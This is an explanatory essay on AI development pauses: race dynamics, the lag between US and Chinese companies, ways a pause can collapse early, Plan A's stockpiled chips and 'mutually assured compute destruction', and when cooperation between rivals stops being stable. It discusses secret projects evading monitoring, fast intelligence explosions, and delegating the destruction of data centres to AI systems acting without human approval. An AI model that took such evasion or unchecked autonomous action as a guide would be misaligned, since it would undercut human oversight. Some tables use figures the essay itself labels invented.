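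Gan also finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since nobody could get ahead. This qualifies the warning from *Racing to the Precipice*. A level start is dangerous when speeding up slightly can win the race, but labs have no reason to speed up if it can't give them a lead. They would have to keep sharing after the restart for this to work. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that their findings also reach foreign rivals.

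*The IAEA Solution* analyses another possible bargain between a leader and a laggard, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but it doesn't work in every case. The AI Futures Project suggests that the companies could gradually reduce the pressure to compete if they had risk assessments they all trusted, though any leading company could still break away and restart the race.

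Some of the people who would have to agree to a pause have said they want to. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would also prefer that but doubted anyone could enforce it, and he has since called a full halt undesirable. Such statements are easy to make, but they are consistent with companies racing mainly because they expect others to.

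Inspection during the pause can also remove a company's fear that a rival is secretly ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. If a company can check that nobody has trained a stronger model, it has one less reason to hurry. It may still worry that rivals have developed better methods, which are much harder to inspect than large training runs.

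### A sudden lead for one developer

An unforeseen jump by one developer may involve no race at first, because nobody else is close. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take full precautions if its lead is at least as large as the enmity between developers. If racing is the only risk considered, such a jump could be much safer than a restart in which five companies start with equal capabilities.

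But the developer has to know how far ahead it is. In the two-lab example, the lab that knew only its own capability ran a 40 per cent risk even if its rival was far behind. An unforeseen jump may also leave the developer's security and tests out of date.

Rivals will react once they learn the restart date. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a moderately hostile or weak laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in related work a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. A large lead may also give one company or government great power over everyone else. These models don't count that as a harm, so a sudden lead isn't necessarily good even if they predict a low risk of disaster.

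### How far rivals trail

The leader's lead at the restart depends on who trails it and why. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI companies were six to seven months behind American ones. It thinks they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from following the American companies closely.

Chinese companies benefit from following American ones in several ways. They train models on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, use methods that others have already proved, and buy training material after its price has fallen. They may also benefit from theft. The larger estimate starts from computing power. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which the think tank IFP calculates should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation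 cuts that lead by about half.

Both figures are rough. The shorter gap is based on release dates, and ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often delay releasing their best models. Evidence on distillation is scarce, and its value may be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data others collect by 90 to 99 per cent. ChinaTalk points out that customers can still see a coding model's actions even when its reasoning is hidden, so companies can still learn from those actions.

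The AI Futures Project puts the United States' current lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have no new American work to copy. By that estimate, a 12-month pause by the United States alone would end with the two countries about level, and a 24-month pause would probably end with China ahead.

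A joint pause, by contrast, could let Chinese companies catch up in models while staying far behind in chips. If they start with a sixteenth of the American leaders' computing power and theirs doubles every six months, in two years they would have as much as the leaders had at the start. They could then train a model as good as the best existing one, even without better methods, if the rules allowed it. But if American computing power grew just as fast, the ratio would still be 16 to 1, so an American lead would probably open again after the pause. Restrictions on chip sales could slow China's growth and widen the gap. Competing American companies have no such gap between them, so a level start is likely to cause more racing among them.

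If a leader keeps its lead through the pause, how cautious it can be without losing that lead depends on how fast capabilities rise afterward. The table shows how long the leader could delay using a new model in further development before a rival caught up.

| Lead at the restart | Rival climbs at nine times the old pace | At five times | At the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 months | 20–24 days | 37–43 days | 6–7 months |
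| 12 months | 41 days | 73 days | 12 months |
| 13–14 months | 44–47 days | 79–85 days | 13–14 months |

These figures are derived from the estimates above and assume that the rival keeps improving while the leader waits. A rival that depends on copying might not. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held back their models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A leader that keeps its new models unreleased and secure can therefore plan on a lead closer to the longer ones.

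If the rival advanced at nine times the old pace, even the longest lead in the table would not cover the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants companies to wait. At five times the old pace, a lead of a year or more would cover 60 days but not 90. If gates held everyone to the old pace, even a six-month lead would cover the full 90 days twice over.

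## What happens if the pause ends before its planned date

A pause may end before the date set by law. If it does, people can still estimate the size of the capability jump, but they won't have known when to be ready for it.

### How a pause can end early

Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, lists several ways a ceiling on training could suddenly disappear:

- The law expires, and the legislature doesn't renew it.
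- The law makes the end of the pause depend on some condition, and events meet it.
- The government repeals the law because its view of AI has changed, or because it dislikes the effects of the pause.
- A rival's success alarms the government, as Sputnik did.
- A court rules that the pause is illegal.

He thinks a sudden end is plausible but far from inevitable. A pause can also stay in force on paper while developers evade it.

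Some of these endings give much more notice than others. A lawsuit or a repeal bill usually takes months, and anyone can follow its progress. An expiry date is public from the start, though people who expected a renewal may have done nothing to prepare. A government might drop its pause within days of a foreign breakthrough. If one country secretly breaks an agreement, the others may get no notice.

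Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide early what will replace a ceiling, preferably safety audits of training runs or a ceiling that rises gradually. In its proposals for American law, the AI Futures Project similarly treats a full pause as a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready. Such planning helps only if the replacement rules are ready before the pause fails.

The restart can also happen later than planned. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, has pointed out that people who foresee a jump may delay the restart or restart slowly. This is an advantage of foresight, since a government that expects a dangerous jump doesn't have to allow it on the planned date.

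Postponing the restart makes the jump bigger if chips keep accumulating. Computing power that grows sixteenfold over a two-year pause would grow 256-fold over four years. A government that delays because the jump looks too large will face a larger one next time and have more reason to delay again. The pause could then continue until politics change and it ends on an unplanned date. To avoid this, the government would have to also limit the accumulation of chips or begin a slow restart early.

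### Plan A and its growing stock of chips

*AI 2040: Plan A* shows how large this problem could become. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a scenario it recommends but doesn't predict. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They hold back new methods but keep building chips, pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040.

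Each country would inspect the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's designers estimate the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that the plan lets the number of chips grow because governments can count and guard chips, whereas new methods leak easily to secret projects. Extra chips also let developers make up for the lost performance of safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text people can read.

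*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piled up inside a city with a fire at its gates. Forethought is sympathetic to the plan overall, but worries that the deal could collapse and developers could then use all those chips at once to set off an intelligence explosion.

By the plan's figures, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030, so it increases roughly a hundredfold by 2033. Growth then slows, but computing power increases another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The hundredfold increase by 2033 would therefore make it about 25 times as fast (5 × 5), and the ten-thousandfold increase by 2040 would make it about 625 times as fast (5⁴), which Forethought rounds to 600.

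| Year the deal collapses | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | What would have taken a year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 14.6 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Forethought describes these times as a couple of weeks and "as little as a single day", though its arithmetic gives somewhat less than a day for 2040. The 2040 figure is very uncertain because the plan allows growth of between about 1.3 and 2 times a year after 2033, which means the explosion could take from about five hours to a day and a half.

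The fivefold rule matters even more. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a tenfold increase makes research only about 3.2 times as fast, so a year would shrink to 36 days if the pause collapsed in 2033 and to under four days if it collapsed in 2040.

Some work also takes a fixed time however many chips a laboratory has. An experiment that needs a week to give a result can't be finished within a 14-hour explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that chips can't shorten 5 per cent of a one-year explosion, or 18 days. The explosion would then take about 32 days after a collapse in 2033 and 19 days after one in 2040, so another hundredfold increase in chips would save less than two weeks. The fivefold rule already allows for some such delays, because without any, ten times the computing power would make progress ten times as fast. But the rule may not hold across four successive tenfold steps.

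The 14 hours is probably much too short. But if the pause collapsed and an explosion followed within a month, governments would still have almost no time to write rules or test models, even if they had known the size of the jump for years.

Unused methods would also accumulate, because under the plan companies publish their new methods and an international body bans those it considers too dangerous. A country that left the deal could adopt the banned methods almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and knowledge to start their own intelligence explosion, and each might start early for fear that another would.

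The effect of the extra speed depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion already had a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the chance of extinction was 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, the plan could create a new danger.

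### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

The plan's designers expected this objection and answered it with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists this among the plan's four main principles, under the heading of making progress reversible.

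The United States would put nearly all its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular coded messages from the rival country to keep working. If the deal broke down, each owner could destroy its own data centres as it withdrew, so that neither side had to bomb anything. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that putting the data centres further from the rival would make either a war over them or their survival more likely.

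Both countries would keep a smaller stock of chips in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. If the deal collapsed, they would return to this stock, and any race would then start with about as much computing power as if the deal had never happened.

For this to work, they would have to destroy almost all the world's computing power. By 2040 there would be 10,000 times as much as in 2030, so destroying 99 per cent of it would still leave 100 times the 2030 level. By the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion would then be 25 times as fast as it would have been in 2030.

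The United States and China would also have to respond to a violation quickly. If discovering it and responding took three days, a 14.6-day intelligence explosion would be a fifth of the way through, and a 14-hour one would have finished. Forethought doubts that either country could be sure of acting in time. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

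Forethought's greatest doubt is whether a government would go through with destroying the chips in its rival's data centres. The rival would destroy that government's chips in return, and this threat would deter an attack as it does with nuclear weapons. To prevent the rival from quickly rebuilding, the government would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

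Destruction might not help the side that had kept the deal. In 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power under the plan and China 20 per cent. In cold storage, the shares would be 80 and 8 per cent. If the United States broke the deal, China could punish it only by dropping from a little over half of American computing power to a tenth of it. To do that, China's leaders would have to fear a fast explosion more than losing the race, and so would every later government for as long as the deal lasted.

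Forethought suggests handing the decision from people to highly reliable AI systems as the danger grows. These systems would detect a violation and destroy the data centres without waiting for approval. This would prevent human hesitation, but a false alarm could cause a catastrophe. If such a system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each month (an invented figure), it would have about an 11 per cent chance of destroying most of the economy by mistake within ten years.

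If governments foresee the size of the jump, they can put data centres where they could be destroyed, before filling them with chips. Few governments would give up chips that were already running in safe places at home. But the agreement to destroy the chips must still be in force when someone needs to use it, and early planning cannot guarantee that.

### Freezing the hardware instead

Governments could avoid much of the problem by not building the extra chips. Forethought's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement failed, developers would have far less unused computing power to exploit.

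Freezing hardware first would give up the safety advantages of plentiful chips. Developers would have less computing power to spare for models that reason in readable text, and might turn sooner to more efficient models whose reasoning people can't follow. Better methods would also leak to secret projects more easily than chips would. Forethought isn't sure which course is safer, but leans towards freezing hardware first because it is easier to reverse. A government can add chips later if needed, but persuading anyone to destroy a trillion-dollar industry would be very hard.

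One reader of the plan's announcement proposed going further and dismantling the supply chain. Governments would destroy a large share of existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them. The reader guessed that even if the agreement later collapsed and everyone raced at full speed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. Governments could use that time to negotiate a new agreement. (The guess has some support from China's attempt to build its own most advanced chip-making machines, which another reader dated from about 2019 and expected to take several more years.)

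In reply, the AI Futures Project said this might be as good as Plan A or better. Its main concern was secret projects, because a hidden group with 100,000 chips could have a large advantage in a world with almost no data centres, but would have little in a world full of them. It also said that a deal brings much less benefit if AI barely improves while the deal lasts, however slow the restart is.

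Both sides take the possibility of collapse seriously but draw opposite conclusions from it. The plan is designed to get as much safety work as possible out of capable AI while the deal lasts. The reader wants danger to return as slowly as possible if the deal fails. The reader's approach depends less on anyone behaving well after the collapse, since a lack of factories limits every government, including one that never cared about the agreement. But its political difficulties come at the start, when governments may be least willing to accept them.

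### An agreement with a clock

Growing stocks of chips can also make the pause more likely to collapse early. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Each wants the pause to hold but might gain by secretly developing AI while the other waits. The pause can last only if each country has enough time to notice the other's secret development and respond.

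A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. If the leader halts, copying becomes less useful as the gap closes. In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower catches up in

T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and u compares progress from copying with progress from the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. With u at 3.9 and δ at 0.13, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

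During an honest pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries' computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, this doubles the speed of the follower's own research each year. After one year u has halved, and by the simple formula a follower that broke the agreement would need just over eight months to catch up. After two years it would need about five. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two.

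The leader still appears to be six months ahead, but it has less than half the time to respond that it had at the start of the pause. An inspection system that reliably finds violations within ten months would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

Gan then works out when both countries would still choose to cooperate. He gives each country a value of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for a secret advance that its rival doesn't answer. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own development and both countries race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average to a country that expects to be caught with probability q, which is no better than cooperating once q reaches about 32 per cent.

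As the time to respond shrinks, the countries must monitor each other more intensively to keep that probability at 32 per cent. But neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from avoiding a race. With the costs Gan chose, they reach this limit when the response time falls to 6.89 months, which in his example happens 18.9 months into a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
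|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Both countries have equal computing power | Never |

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds for as long as the model applies. After month 31.8, a cheating follower could not catch up before the planned restart. Shared safety research helps sustain cooperation by making it safer and therefore more valuable.

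The last row is a problem for Plan A, which narrows the gap in computing power between the two countries. In that row, the follower is still six months behind but catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The dates depend on values that Gan says he chose for illustration, and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats from the start of the 36-month pause and passes the waiting leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the capability range first after it restarts. Even at the point where monitoring deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

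If his earlier estimates of catastrophe replace the milder ones in the game, a race at the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent risk. The leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a violation, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The threat would work only after 6.1 months of safety research had made a race safe enough, and cooperation could then hold until month 10.4. Forethought's doubt about destroying data centres is similar, since in both cases a government may find the consequences of carrying out its own threat too severe.

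In a passage quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, Plan A's designers instead expect the deal to become more stable over time because reliable lie detectors make cheating very hard. One of the designers puts the chance of such detectors in that scenario at about two in three. In Gan's terms, they would make monitoring cheaper, and his table shows that this can matter a great deal. But inspectors would also have more to check. If computing power grows a hundredfold, the share of it that they can tolerate losing track of falls to a hundredth of what it was.

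The response time would probably also shrink more slowly under Plan A than in Gan's example, where computing power quadruples every year. Under the plan, computing power would grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 a year after 2033. If everything else in the example stays the same, the simple formula suggests that the response time would fall below 6.89 months after three to eight years, depending on the growth rate. The planned five-year pause lies in the middle of that range. Gan does not make this calculation, and it leaves out the narrowing gap between the two countries. If governments froze computing power entirely, the response time would not shrink for this reason.

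### Planned and unplanned ends in one formula

An assessment of a pause has to cover the chance that it fails as well as what happens if it works. If p is the probability that the pause lasts until its planned end, then

risk = p × R(planned) + (1 − p) × R(collapse),

where R(planned) is the risk of catastrophe if the restart happens as intended and R(collapse) is the risk if the pause ends early.

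The people behind Plan A think p could be low. They estimate about a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously weakens within ten years. They are less worried about a secret project overtaking AI development under the deal. A reply from their side under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives about a 10 per cent chance that such a project matches top human experts undetected before 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives 20 per cent for a broader set of cases, including one in which a secret project is only on course to overtake development under the deal.

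The same designer estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if a ten-year version of Plan A goes well, and 20 per cent if there is no slowdown. Even if every collapse ended in disaster, these figures would favour trying the plan as long as the deal had more than about a 21 per cent chance of lasting. If that chance were 50 per cent, the overall chance of a great future would be 47.5 per cent (0.5 × 95).

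Someone less worried about ordinary AI development would need much more confidence that the deal would last. On the same harsh assumption, if the chance of a great future without a slowdown were 60 per cent, the deal would need a 63 per cent chance of lasting, and if it were 90 per cent, the deal would need a 95 per cent chance. So people can agree about how fragile an agreement is and still disagree about whether to attempt it.

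The formula also shows why a longer pause isn't always safer. If the chance of collapse is the same every year and reaches 50 per cent over ten years, a two-year pause has an 87 per cent chance of lasting until its planned end, and a five-year pause has 71 per cent. **The risks in the next table are invented.** They reflect the idea that a longer pause makes a planned restart safer, because people learn more, but makes a collapse more dangerous, because more chips have piled up.

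| Length of pause | Chance it lasts | Risk if it lasts | Risk if it collapses | Overall risk | Overall risk if every collapse carries 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% | 20% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| 5 years | 71% | 12% | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| 10 years | 50% | 8% | 70% | 39% | 24% |

In this example, the ten-year pause has the safest planned restart but the highest overall risk. Limiting the damage from a collapse cuts the ten-year pause's overall risk from 39 to 24 per cent and makes the five-year pause the best of the three. A government that wants a long pause therefore has most to gain from freezing hardware, or from a workable way to remove extra chips.

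A laboratory can also schedule its safety research so that an early end does less harm. Suppose it plans to devote all its computing power to safety research for one year of a two-year pause, and the usual small share for the other. In Gan's model, the order makes no difference to the total learned if the pause lasts. If the pause collapses after 12 months, a laboratory that did the intensive year first will have cut the risk from later models to about 6 per cent of what it would have been with no research, compared with 36 per cent for one that left it until last.

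Rules for the restart can also be ready from the first day of the pause. A legislature could pass a separate law that brings testing gates into force whenever the pause ends, including if it expires or a court strikes it down. But a government rushing to catch up with a rival could repeal both laws together, and the gates would not constrain a foreign country that had already broken the agreement.
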